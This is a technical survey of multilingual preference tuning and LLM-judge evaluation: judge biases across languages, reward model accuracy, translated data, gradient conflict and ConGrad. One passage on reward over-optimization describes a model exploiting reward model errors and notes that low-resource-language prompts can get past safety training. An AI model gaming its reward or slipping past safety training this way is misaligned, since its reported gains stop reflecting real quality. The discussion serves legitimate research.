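Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 65 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 72 percent of the time. A true margin of 30 points would then appear as 13, instead of 9 with a single judge. In practice, judges share errors. Zhou and colleagues found that different evaluators largely agreed on which languages to grade generously, and a vote among them would preserve that bias.

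Fu and Liu tested a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya. On correct-or-incorrect verdicts, the vote was more consistent across languages than the worst of the three models on four of the five tasks, but it beat the best on only two. On grades from 1 to 5, it never beat the best. A vote therefore mainly protects against choosing a bad judge. Fu and Liu measured consistency, so their results don't show that the vote agreed better with speakers.

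A single judge can also evaluate the same answer in several languages. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) had a judge translate each question and proposed answer, evaluate every version, and then reconsider after seeing its conflicting verdicts and reasons. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy on a commonsense test from 67.0 to 72.9 percent and κ from 0.22 to 0.39. A simple vote across the languages lowered accuracy on the same test to 50.4 percent, so the gain came from the reconsideration. The method also raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a causal reasoning test from 85.5 to 88.6 percent. All these tests have known answers, and it is not yet known whether the method helps a judge compare two open-ended replies.

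Changing the judge's prompt takes fewer resources, but its effects are hard to predict. Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine ways of prompting four judges. Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average grade by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's grades for the same answers dropped by 2.16 points on a five-point scale. With translated instructions, Gemma's scores for translations involving African languages had a correlation of 0.46 with human scores, compared with 0.22 for Aya's. Liu and colleagues found that translated instructions made almost no difference for Jev. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs testing before it is used with another.

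Special training has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues found that grades from M-Prometheus, an open judge trained on evaluation data in many languages, still differed significantly between languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* used the same judge and found that it graded free-text answers from Qwen2.5 14B, the model its developers had built it from, most harshly. Jev's advantage is mostly its price, which is about a thirty-seventh of GPT-6.1's.

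Jev's probabilities also indicate which verdicts are doubtful. When Liu and colleagues kept only the MENLO verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 84.0 percent, but they lost 47 percent of the pairs. Such filtering is a poor way to compare gains between languages, because the discarded pairs are likely to be the close contests and the share discarded may differ by language.

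Grades can be corrected by subtracting each language's average leniency, which reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9 percent on average in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Correcting win rates instead requires an estimate of *a* for each language, which depends on judgments from people who speak it. The speakers judge a sample of the contests, and the developer uses the rate at which the judge agrees with them as the estimate of *a*. Dividing the reported margin by 2*a* − 1 then gives an estimate of the true margin.

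This correction works well only if the judge is already good. Suppose speakers check 200 pairs in each of two languages. If the judge agrees with them 90 percent of the time and reports a margin of 24 points, the uncertainty in that rate puts the true margin between about 27 and 33 points. If it agrees 65 percent of the time and reports 9 points, the range is about 21 to 54, before allowing for sampling error in the 9 points itself. A judgment took about five minutes in Pariksha, so three speakers who each checked 200 pairs would need about 50 hours in total. In a language where the judge agrees with speakers only 65 percent of the time, the developer would do better to use the speakers' verdicts directly.

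## Scarce preference data and reward models that are weaker in some languages

Some of the unevenness probably comes from the training data. Developers use translation systems to create preference pairs and reward models to label them, and both work better in some languages than in others. Tuning can therefore help one language less than another even if the model could learn equally well in both.

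### Translated preference data

An early attempt was Okapi, the 2023 project that Viet Lai and colleagues describe in *Instruction-tuned Large Language Models in Multiple Languages*. It covers 26 languages, which they class as 8 high-resource, 11 medium-resource and 7 low-resource. They translated an English instruction dataset, had the models they were tuning answer the translated prompts, and translated the answers back into English for ChatGPT to rank. This produced about 42,000 comparisons per language, according to Lin and colleagues.

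In Okapi, ChatGPT ranked English translations of the answers. A translation system can turn a clumsy Vietnamese sentence into ordinary English, or a good one into nonsense, so the rankings contained little information about how an answer read in Vietnamese. Lai and colleagues tuned a separate model for each language, and multilingual models without any preference tuning later outperformed these models. Dang and colleagues suspect that the translated data was the reason, but Okapi also built on older models, BLOOM and LLaMA, so the data may not be the only cause.

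In the 23-language experiment, Dang and colleagues tried to make use of bad translations. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For each Turkish prompt, for example, Command R+, a model trained for multilingual use, wrote an answer directly in Turkish. Command, which is mainly proficient in English, answered the English version of the prompt, and the team translated that answer into Turkish. A reward model then picked the better answer. It ranked the translated answer as worse in 91 percent of cases, so the pairs mostly steer the model away from translationese, the unnatural wording typical of translated text.

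The pairs may not teach much else. Suppose a model learned only to spot the translated answer, and gave the other answer a 91 percent chance of being the chosen one. Its average loss would be

−0.91 log 0.91 − 0.09 log 0.09 ≈ 0.30

The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the model could more than halve it without learning anything about which answers are helpful. The translated answers also came from the weaker model, and the 91 percent figure doesn't separate bad translation from bad content. In English, neither answer was a translation, so the two answers in each pair differ only in which model wrote them.

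How much a language gains from such pairs probably depends on how well the translation system handles it, though nobody has tested this inference. If the system produces gibberish in a language, the pairs teach Aya to avoid gibberish it might never have written. If the translations are nearly perfect, the pairs compare the content of two answers, as the English ones do. The pairs would help most against translationese in languages where the translated answers contain the same unnatural phrasing as Aya's own. Dang and colleagues give the 91 percent as a single figure for all the languages, and a breakdown by language would be a first test of this inference.

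There is better evidence that answers written directly in a language make good training data. In *Multilingual Arbitrage*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Aya 23 8B on answers that Llama 3 wrote directly in seven languages. They trained another on Llama 3's English answers, translated into the other six. The first copy's win rate was 48.9 percent higher in relative terms. The training was instruction tuning, without rejected answers, but the result suggests that the reward model correctly preferred direct answers in most cases.

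### Reward model accuracy by language

A reward model's accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer marked as better. Guessing would score 50 percent. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) measured this accuracy in more than 20 languages, with about 2,870 pairs in each. They translated an English benchmark with Google Translate, then had people check the translations and removed prompts with several errors or with concepts specific to English. However, Zhou and colleagues, who used the same data to test judges, describe the translations as professional. The labels came from the English pairs, so if a mistranslation made the better answer the worse one, a reward model that correctly preferred the other answer would be marked wrong.

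The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two reward models that output scores and of GPT-4 Turbo, which compares the two answers as a judge.

| Language | URM Llama 3.1 8B | BTRM Qwen 2 7B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.8 | 75.4 | 84.7 |
| Portuguese | 79.4 | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| Turkish | 75.5 | 69.9 | 82.9 |
| Greek | 73.3 | 60.5 | 82.7 |
| Hindi | 72.9 | 60.9 | 83.2 |
| Hebrew | 64.0 | 70.3 | 82.4 |

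The standard error is roughly one point, so the large differences can't be due to chance. URM is much weaker in Hebrew than in Spanish, while BTRM does worst in Greek and Hindi and reasonably well in Hebrew. The developer's choice of reward model therefore partly determines which languages receive poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy varies by only 3.3 points across all the languages.

Gureja and colleagues found that models used as judges performed 3 percent worse on average outside English, while other types of reward model performed more than 8 percent worse. The reward model URM dropped 20.8 points on everyday chat, which multilingual preference tuning is mainly supposed to improve, but only 6.6 on reasoning.

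The DPO loss shows how wrong labels weaken training. Let z be the quantity inside σ in that loss, so that a larger z means the model has moved further toward the better answer. Suppose the labels are right with probability a, and the model has no way of telling which ones are wrong. The average loss is then

−a log σ(z) − (1 − a) log σ(−z)

which is lowest at z = log [a / (1 − a)]. With URM's accuracy of 79.8 percent in Spanish, the best z is 1.37. With its 64.0 percent in Hebrew, the best z is 0.58, so training would move the model less than half as far. More Hebrew pairs of the same quality would make the estimate of z more precise but wouldn't raise it.

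Differences in reward model accuracy can't be the main explanation for the uneven gains in the 23-language experiment. Spanish is one of the easiest languages for the reward models tested on M-RewardBench and Hindi is one of the hardest, yet Hindi gained far more than Spanish with both methods. Dang and colleagues used a different reward model, from Cohere, which may have had different weaknesses. Their pairs were also easier to judge than those in M-RewardBench if bad translation usually made the worse answer obvious.

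Reward models have become much more accurate since then, but the gap between languages has not narrowed. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was built on a multilingual model but trained on English preferences only. It averaged 88.2 percent on M-RewardBench, 12 points more than URM. Skywork averaged 90.7 percent in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies about 87.3 percent in the other languages, a gap of 3.4 points. URM averaged 78.6 and 75.3 percent for the same groups, a gap of 3.3 points.

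These tests also leave out the languages where reward models are likely to be worst. *Lost in Translation* (2026) notes that none of M-RewardBench's languages counts as low-resource, and adds Bengali and Kazakh to a similar benchmark for models that judge answers about images. A reward model's accuracy in Greek doesn't show how accurate it is in Yoruba or Irish.

### Agreement between the reward model and GPT-4

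Dang and colleagues checked their own reward model against GPT-4 Turbo, the judge they later used to measure the gains. Both chose between answers from Command and Command R+ to 512 prompts in each language. Among the languages listed, agreement was lowest in Turkish and highest in Portuguese:

| Language | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Turkish | 84.4% |
| German | 85.5% |
| English | 87.9% |
| Vietnamese | 88.7% |
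| Portuguese | 91.0% |
| Average of 23 languages | 87.3% |

The 6.6-point difference between Turkish and Portuguese is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. But two models can agree by making the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't measure their accuracy. If their errors were independent and both were equally accurate, 87.3 percent agreement would imply that each was right about 93 percent of the time. But the same agreement could arise if both were right on 60 percent of the pairs and both were wrong on 27.3 percent. If each were right on half of the remaining pairs, their accuracy would be only about 66 percent. Shared mistakes are plausible because both models may, for instance, favor long answers or miss the same factual errors in Turkish.

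High agreement with the reward model also makes the judge a weaker check on the results, even though it is a separate model. If GPT-4 Turbo gives high ratings to nearly everything the reward model scores highly, a model tuned to score well on one will usually score well on the other, whether or not Turkish speakers find its answers better.

### Reward over-optimization

A model can raise its reward by writing better answers or by writing answers that the reward model overrates. The more it gains from overrated answers, the less the reward measures quality, and eventually quality can fall while the reward keeps rising. This is called reward over-optimization.

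Suppose a reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed. If the two have the same standard deviation, error accounts for half of a high-scoring answer's advantage on average. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, it accounts for 80 percent. A chat model tuned in one language of each kind would appear to improve in both, but most of its apparent gain in the noisier language would come from reward error.

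Over-optimization against the reward model may explain why the largest RLOO run got worse after half a pass through its data. Dang and colleagues note that prompts in low-resource languages can get past the safety training of language models. They suggest that reward models, which developers usually build from language models, have similar weaknesses. More languages and prompts would have given the model being trained more chances to exploit those weaknesses.

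Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the length of training may matter more than the number of languages. The large run began to decline about half a pass through its 230,000 prompts, or after about 115,000. The smaller RLOO runs ended near that point, having gone through 50,000 prompts twice. If all the runs used the same batch size, the English-only run might also have declined had it gone on longer. Researchers could check by comparing the reward with the judge's verdicts in each language as training continues. If the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, mainly in low-resource languages, their explanation would look much stronger.

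Zhang and colleagues saw a milder problem in Danish. A version of DPO that generated and scored new answers during training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model on Danish benchmarks, while ordinary DPO on answers collected beforehand gained about 0.6. They think constant feedback from the reward model amplified its biases, but they tested one method in one language and call the result suggestive. The result also appears to conflict with the 23-language experiment, where RLOO did better than DPO. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues trained DPO on the model's own answers, while Dang and colleagues used answers from other models.

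### Choosing the best teacher for each prompt

One way to improve weak data is to take each answer from the model that handles the prompt best, which Odumakinde and colleagues call multilingual arbitrage. They use it for instruction tuning, but it could also supply the chosen answers for preference pairs.

They translated 10,000 English prompts into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian, and kept the English versions. Three to five teacher models, depending on the language, then answered each prompt. The teachers included general models such as Llama 3, models for groups of related languages, and models specialized in Chinese or Turkish. Cohere's reward model, which was also used in the 23-language experiment, selected the best answer to each prompt, and the team trained Aya 23 8B on the selected answers. To save computing time, they also trained a small "router" that predicts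 from the prompt which teacher will score highest, so that only one has to answer.

A model's specialty was a poor guide to its usefulness. The Chinese specialist supplied 30.7 percent of the Chinese answers, but the Turkish specialist supplied only 0.6 percent of the Turkish answers. Assigning each language to its specialist would have been a poor choice for Turkish, at least by the reward model's scores.

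The next table shows the relative increase in win rate, in percent, over training on a single teacher. These are not margins, so they can't be compared with the gains in points from other experiments.

| Language | Reward model selects | Router predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 114.5 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 75.7 | 43.4 |
| Ukrainian | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| English | 55.2 | 0.4 |
| Turkish | 52.2 | 59.6 |
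| German | 31.7 | 28.8 |
| French | 22.5 | −4.4 |

Odumakinde and colleagues' results by language don't support their conclusion that Turkish and Ukrainian, which they class as medium-resource, benefited more than the five high-resource languages. They report averages of 56.1 percent for the medium-resource languages and 35.7 percent for the high-resource ones when the reward model made the selection. The results by language also average 56.1 percent for Turkish and Ukrainian, but they average 59.9 percent for the other five, because Chinese and Arabic did so well.

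Turkish and Ukrainian did gain more with the router, an average of 51.7 percent compared with 14.2 percent for the other languages. They also gained the most from selection by the reward model when it was compared with picking teachers at random. The method therefore helped both languages, but whether it helped them more than the others depends on the comparison. None of the seven languages is low-resource, and arbitrage can't do much for a language that every available teacher writes badly.

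### The model's own language imbalance as a preference label

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, replaced the reward model with a rough ranking based on a model's tendency to answer better in English than in other languages. Llama 3 8B answered each prompt in English and in another language, such as Russian, then translated each answer into the other language. In both languages, they treated the answer first written in English as chosen and the one first written in Russian as rejected. They tuned the model on these pairs with a form of DPO, then repeated the process with the improved model.

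Dang and colleagues' reward model had rejected translated answers in 91 percent of cases, whereas here the translated answer is always preferred outside English. Both choices can be right because the starting models differ greatly in ability. Command R+ writes well in many languages. Llama 3 did so badly in Russian, often answering in the wrong language, that GPT-4 gave Llama 3's direct answers an average of 2.2 out of 10 and the translated ones 7.8. In Spanish, the scores were 8.3 and 9.3.

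The labels are therefore most reliable in the languages where the model is weakest. GPT-4 agreed with the labels for 79 percent of Japanese pairs, 74 percent of Russian pairs and 57 percent of Spanish pairs. With 100 pairs per language, the Spanish figure can't be distinguished from the 50 percent agreement expected by chance.

Russian also gained the most in the first round, with a margin of 61.5 points over the starting model, and English gained the least, with 15.3 points. Some of the Russian gain must come from the model answering in Russian more often. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2 7B, which seldom uses the wrong language, the first-round gains were much more even, between 21.0 and 31.2 points. As the languages become more equal, the labels also become less reliable. In the second Llama round, the gains were smaller and closer together.

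In Bengali and Swahili, the model's own poor translations limited the method. After two rounds, Llama 3's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 1.05 to 4.49 percent in Bengali and from 1.01 to 2.07 percent in Swahili. With Google Translate instead, the final rates were 5.99 and 3.45 percent. Better translation thus produced a better training signal, though the model remained far behind GPT-4 Turbo in both languages. Yang and colleagues think that tuning can't make up for the small amount of pretraining data in these languages.

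### An English-tuned model's reward in other languages

The derivation of DPO implies that a model tuned this way contains its own reward, β log [p(y) / p₀(y)]. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, applies the reward from English DPO to answers in other languages.

The model writes ten answers to a Bengali prompt. To score them, the researchers replace the prompt with its English original and add an instruction to answer in Bengali. Each answer's score is how much English tuning has raised its probability given this new prompt, minus a penalty for length. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. The model trains on such pairs in all the languages, and then a second round begins.

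The English prompt makes a clear difference. For 100 pairs in each language, the researchers compared the reward's choices with GPT-4o's:

| How the reward is computed | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt, original answer | 61% | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Prompt and answer in the same language | 56% | 57% | 54% | 57% |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 46% | 47% | 46% | 48% |

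The reward was no more accurate than guessing when answers were translated before scoring, which is a reason for caution about the back-translation in Okapi. Accuracy on the English pairs was 71 percent, so even the best version of the reward was less accurate in the other languages.

The team also tested lower-resource languages. The table below shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo before tuning and after two rounds, for this method and for the earlier one based on language imbalance. The experiments used different starting models and judges, so win rates are comparable only across languages within one method.

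| Language | Language imbalance | Change in log-odds | Implicit reward | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.1% to 39.3% | 0.18 | 17.4% to 32.1% | 0.81 |
| Thai | 2.8% to 28.1% | 2.61 | 14.2% to 29.6% | 0.93 |
| Bengali | 1.1% to 4.5% | 1.49 | 4.4% to 14.1% | 1.28 |
| Swahili | 1.0% to 2.1% | 0.73 | 3.4% to 6.3% | 0.63 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the win rate divided by the rate of not winning. In the Bradley-Terry formula, equal improvements in quality raise the log-odds equally, but they raise the win rate by fewer points when it is close to zero. With the implicit reward method, Bengali gained fewer percentage points than English but more in log-odds, while Swahili, which started with the lowest win rate, gained the least on both scales. With the language imbalance method, Swahili gained more in log-odds than English but less than Thai or Bengali.

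Longer answers probably account for part of these gains. In the main experiment with the implicit reward, the average win rate across the five languages (English, Spanish, Russian, German and French) rose by 12.7 points, but by only 6.0 points with length control. The team reports no length-controlled results for Bengali, Swahili and Thai.

### Ranking many answers in one language

CroCo, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, relies on a more accurate reward model and a careful choice of pairs. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had the model they were tuning write 64 answers to each prompt. The Skywork reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring one became the chosen answer, and the rejected one was the answer with a score closest to

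average score − 2 × standard deviation

For example, if the 64 scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 6, the rejected answer is the one with the score closest to −2. It is clearly worse than the chosen answer but usually still an attempt at the task. The worst answer might be gibberish, and a model learns little from rejecting it.

Because all 64 answers are in the same language, the reward model only has to rank them roughly correctly. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well it ranks answers in each training language, although its results on M-RewardBench are encouraging for the larger languages.

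They tuned EuroLLM 9B, a model for European languages, and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya. With Qwen3.6 as the judge and ties counted as half a win, EuroLLM's length-controlled win rate against its starting model ranged from 53.8 percent in Danish to 58.4 percent in Dutch. Tiny Aya's ranged from 55.5 percent in English to 66.3 percent in Dutch. A second judge, Magistral, gave Tiny Aya lower win rates, which fell slightly below 50 percent in Danish and English.

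Zhang and colleagues stress the value of training a model on its own answers, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. EuroLLM's average gain on multilingual benchmarks was small either way, at about 0.4 points when they tuned it on its own answers and 0.2 when they tuned it on Tiny Aya's.

Separate EuroLLM models trained on four low-resource languages all improved, with larger gains in Galician and Welsh than in Maltese and Irish. This is the most encouraging result for small languages among these methods. However, all four languages use the Latin script, no human speakers judged the answers, and M-RewardBench covers none of the four. A reward model that is weak in Irish may give higher scores to answers that are well organized but ungrammatical, and a judge with the same weakness would count them as wins.

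### A few hundred labels from speakers

These methods extend English preferences, or a model's existing abilities, to more languages, but they add no information about what Swahili speakers prefer. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) instead starts with up to 500 answer pairs labeled by people. The method records a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing each answer, and fits a simple classifier that uses them to predict which answer people preferred. The classifier then labels up to 50,000 more pairs for ordinary preference tuning.

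On a dataset of multilingual preferences, such classifiers were right 65 to 69 percent of the time in seven languages, including German, Chinese and Japanese. That is slightly better than URM's accuracy in Hebrew. The approach may still depend on how well the model handles the language. In a related test of sentiment classification in African languages, accuracy reached 84 percent for Mozambican Portuguese but only 58 to 60 percent for Amharic, which the researchers attribute to Amharic's different script.

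They also found a reason to doubt labels from preference-tuned chat models. In a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, chosen and rejected answers produced clearly different activations in a model that had only been pretrained. After instruction and preference tuning, the difference was much smaller or gone. If the same happens with, say, Amharic speakers' preferences, labels from a tuned chat model would be a poor substitute for the speakers' own.

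## Transfer and interference between languages trained together

Gains could be uneven even with equally good preference pairs in every language, because all the languages share one set of parameters. Training on Spanish may improve the model's Italian (transfer) or damage its Korean (interference). Both can happen in the same training run, and a per-language win rate reflects only their combined effect.

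### How one update affects two languages

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes a small step the opposite way. If the step uses only Spanish pairs, its effect on the Korean loss is roughly

change in Korean loss ≈ −η (g_Spanish · g_Korean)

where η is the step size and the dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive dot product means that the step lowers both losses. If it is negative, the gradients conflict, and the Spanish step raises the Korean loss.

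Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the Spanish loss and (−0.5, 1) for the Korean loss. The dot product of the two gradients is −0.5. With a learning rate η of 0.1, a step on Spanish alone lowers the Spanish loss by 0.1 and raises the Korean loss by 0.05.

Two languages can both improve when trained together even if their gradients conflict. Suppose the Spanish gradient is (1, 0) and the Korean gradient is (−0.5, 1). Their sum, (0.5, 1), has a positive dot product with both, so both losses fall. But one language can get worse if the other's gradient outweighs its own. If the pooled data contained four times as many Korean pairs as Spanish ones, the Korean gradient would count as (−2, 4), the sum would be (−1, 4), and the Spanish loss would rise.

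Projection removes the part of a gradient g that points against another gradient h:

g′ = g − [ (g · h) / (h · h) ] h

In the original example, the Spanish gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4), and the Korean one becomes (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (0.8, 1.4). A step in this direction improves Spanish about 11 percent more than a step of the same length along the plain sum, and Korean about 8 percent less. In the lopsided case the projected sum is (0.8, 4.4), and the Spanish loss falls instead of rising. Projection thus mainly protects a language that the others would outweigh. With three or more languages it protects them incompletely, because removing one conflict can create another.

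How often languages' gradients conflict during training depends on the model. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the gradients of eight languages, including English and Swahili, during instruction tuning. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity between languages' gradients varied widely and was often negative, meaning the gradients conflicted. In Qwen3 8B, it was positive on average, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts were often concentrated in the early or late layers of the network.

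They then tuned four models with projection and two related methods. These methods raised average scores on reading, science, mathematics and knowledge tests by 0.8 to 1.8 points over ordinary tuning on balanced data. The average improvement across the three methods was 1.3 points for Llama 3 and 1.2 for Qwen3, although Llama 3 should have benefited more if conflict had been holding the models back. Perhaps the rare conflicts in Qwen3 do most of the harm, or perhaps the methods help for some other reason. Hoang and colleagues leave preference tuning to future work.

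### Mixtures of one, five and 23 languages

Dang and colleagues looked for interference in preference tuning by varying the number of languages while keeping the total at about 50,000 prompts. One mixture was all English. Another had 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and a third had about 2,200 in each of 23 languages. The table gives percentage win rates against the starting model, with the win-minus-loss margin in brackets. The last row is the larger experiment with 10,000 prompts per language.

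| Training prompts | DPO, English | DPO, average of 23 | RLOO, English | RLOO, average of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 52.0 (+18.5) | 43.3 (+2.7) | 47.5 (+9.0) | 46.4 (+7.5) |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | 50.5 (+22.0) | 43.8 (+4.7) | 55.5 (+25.0) | 54.4 (+18.6) |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 44.5 (+8.0) | 47.0 (+9.9) | 53.0 (+16.0) | 54.0 (+16.0) |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 57.5 (+26.5) | 50.2 (+11.2) | 53.0 (+18.0) | 53.4 (+16.4) |

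Under DPO with 50,000 prompts, the English win rate falls as languages are added, while the average across languages rises. Dang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more prone to interference than RLOO.

The table supports this conclusion only weakly. The English win rate first fell from 52.0 to 50.5 percent, but the loss rate fell by more, so the margin grew. The second drop coincides with a cut in English pairs from 10,000 to about 2,200, so English may have had too little data. The run in the last row again used 10,000 English pairs, with 22 other languages instead of four, and it had the highest English margin. Lack of English data is therefore a better explanation than interference, although this run also trained for longer. Chance could also explain much of the second drop, since the difference between two English margins has a standard error of about 9 points.

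The averages over 23 languages are less noisy. Under DPO they rise with every added training language, while under RLOO they are about the same with five training languages as with 23. On the summarization test, though, RLOO's win rate rose from 65.1 percent with five languages to 70.7 percent with 23, so the plateau may be specific to the chat prompts.

### Gains in languages absent from training

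Preference tuning also helped languages that had no prompts in the mixture. Training on English alone produced average gains in the other 22 languages of 2.0 points under DPO and 7.3 under RLOO. Training on five languages produced average gains in the remaining 18 of 3.8 and 19.4 points. Aya 23 had already learned all of these languages in pretraining and instruction tuning, so the result doesn't extend to languages that a model has barely learned.

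The averages also imply that the five training languages gained about 8 points under DPO and 16 under RLOO. RLOO therefore helped languages left out of training about as much as those included. Most of what the model learned must have been skills useful in any language, such as staying on topic. DPO seems to have helped the training languages about twice as much as the others, but with only five training languages, this difference could be due to chance.

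Dang and colleagues suggest that RLOO transfers better than DPO because the model generates fresh answers during training. What the model learned from the DPO pairs may also transfer poorly. Outside English, the rejected answer was nearly always a translation, and learning to avoid German translationese may not help much in Hindi. RLOO also had a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's and a β of 0.01 instead of 0.5, so its model could move much further from the starting point. The team tried several values for each method, but a larger change to the model could by itself produce larger gains in every language.

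Two other experiments suggest that gains from DPO can transfer well to other languages when the pairs consist of the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues tuned EuroLLM on fixed pairs of its own answers in seven languages. Benchmark scores rose by an average of 0.4 points in those languages, and by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish, which were not used in tuning. These gains are tiny, and all three languages have close relatives among the seven. Li and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write new answers for each round of DPO in ten languages. The final model's win rate against the starting model averaged 66.5 percent in the ten languages and 66.8 percent in Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which were not among them. So the source of the answers may matter more for transfer than the choice between DPO and RLOO.

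Zhang and colleagues also tuned EuroLLM on one language at a time. Tuning on all seven together gave slightly better scores in five languages. Spanish went from a loss of 1.3 points when tuned alone to a gain of 0.9 when tuned with the others. Italian fell from a gain of 3.6 to a loss of 1.3. This looks like interference, although the Italian average comes from only three test sets.

### Filtering out conflicting pairs

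ConGrad, the method that Li and colleagues propose, uses projection to decide which preference pairs to keep. It works in rounds:

1. The model writes four answers to each prompt and grades them itself from 0 to 5, following the same English instructions for every language. The highest- and lowest-graded answers form a pair, unless their grades are equal.
2. In the first round, the model trains on all the pairs with DPO, plus a penalty on length. Meanwhile, the program keeps a running average of the gradient for each language.
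3. The program goes through the other languages in random order for each language's average gradient and projects away any conflict. It adds up the results to get one shared direction.
4. In the next round, the updated model writes and grades new answers. The program computes the gradient of each new pair and its cosine similarity to the shared direction, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two gradients.
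5. The model trains only on the half of the pairs in each language with the highest similarity, and the process repeats from step 3.

Suppose the shared direction is (0.8, 1.4), as in the earlier example. The program would probably keep a pair with the gradient (1, 1), which has a similarity of 0.96, and drop a pair with the gradient (−1, 0.5), which has a similarity of −0.06. Training on the remaining pairs uses their unprojected gradients. The program stores compressed gradients because full ones for ten languages would take up too much memory.

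Li and colleagues tested ConGrad on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B over five rounds. They divided 1,000 English prompts evenly among ten languages and translated all but the 100 kept in English. For comparison, they tuned a separate model for each language on all 1,000 prompts. GPT-4o compared the tuned models with their starting models on the Aya evaluation suite. Some of the win rates work out to a whole number of prompts plus a half, so ties apparently count as half a win, and 50 percent means no change.

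The appendix gives the results for each language. These are Llama's win rates after the fifth round, in percent:

| Language | Trained alone | Trained together, all pairs | Filtered by reward margin | Filtered by ConGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 52.5 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 72.0 |
| Spanish | 60.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Portuguese | 59.2 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| French | 73.8 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
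| German | 64.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 | 71.5 |
| English | 55.8 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Japanese | 76.5 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| Korean | 76.0 | 75.0 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Chinese | 71.2 | 64.6 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| Arabic | 71.3 | 64.0 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Average | 66.08 | 66.52 | 70.64 | 72.58 |

Training the languages together barely changed the average, but it raised Italian, Spanish and Portuguese by about 7 to 9 points and lowered Arabic and Chinese by about 7. That could be transfer among related languages and interference with distant ones, but the evidence is weak because French hardly benefited and each difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Arabic also had a tenth as many prompts in the joint run, which could explain its drop without any interference.

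ConGrad did better than unfiltered joint training in all ten languages. Arabic, which had apparently lost the most from joint training, improved the least. It gained only 0.9 points and stayed more than 6 points below the result of training on Arabic alone.

Gemma did far better in Arabic after joint training, with a win rate of 56.9 percent against 31.2 percent when trained on Arabic alone. The comparison is rough because the averages in Gemma's per-language table match different training rounds in the main results. Still, a rate of 31.2 percent means training on Arabic alone made the model worse. A 2-billion-parameter model may grade its own Arabic answers too poorly to learn from them. Whether a language benefits from joint training can therefore depend on the model as well as the language.

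With ConGrad, Gemma's average peaked at 68.57 percent in the fourth round and fell to 64.71 percent in the fifth. Li and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop. Without ConGrad's filtering, Gemma's best average was 59.53 percent.

It is less clear that ConGrad works by reducing conflict between languages. A much simpler filter keeps the pairs with the largest reward margin, which is the gap between the grades of the two answers. It reached 70.64 percent with Llama and peaked at 67.72 percent with Gemma, close enough to ConGrad that chance could explain the difference. A large gap suggests high confidence in the label, so this filter mainly removes doubtful labels.

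When Llama trained on the half of the pairs that ConGrad would discard, its final average was 64.06 percent, only 2.5 points below training on all the pairs. When it trained on the half with the smallest reward margins, the average was 57.27 percent. Pairs with small margins, whose labels are doubtful, thus lowered the average much more than pairs with conflicting gradients.

The two filters keep different pairs. They shared 214 in the second round, when two random selections would have shared about 197. But ConGrad may still be removing mislabeled pairs. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers roughly reverses a pair's DPO gradient at the start of training, so a mislabeled pair's gradient will tend to point away from the shared direction whatever its language. One could test this by filtering each language's pairs by their similarity to that language's own average gradient. If this worked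 as well as ConGrad, conflict between languages would not explain ConGrad's results.

### Preparing a model for a new language

Joint training looks for parameters that suit the training languages on average. Lin and colleagues instead look for parameters from which a model can learn another language quickly. They use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which minimizes

average over languages of L( ω − α ∇L(ω) )

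Here ω is the set of parameters, L is the preference loss in one language, and α is the size of a trial update. The objective is the loss after the trial update, whereas joint training minimizes the loss before it.

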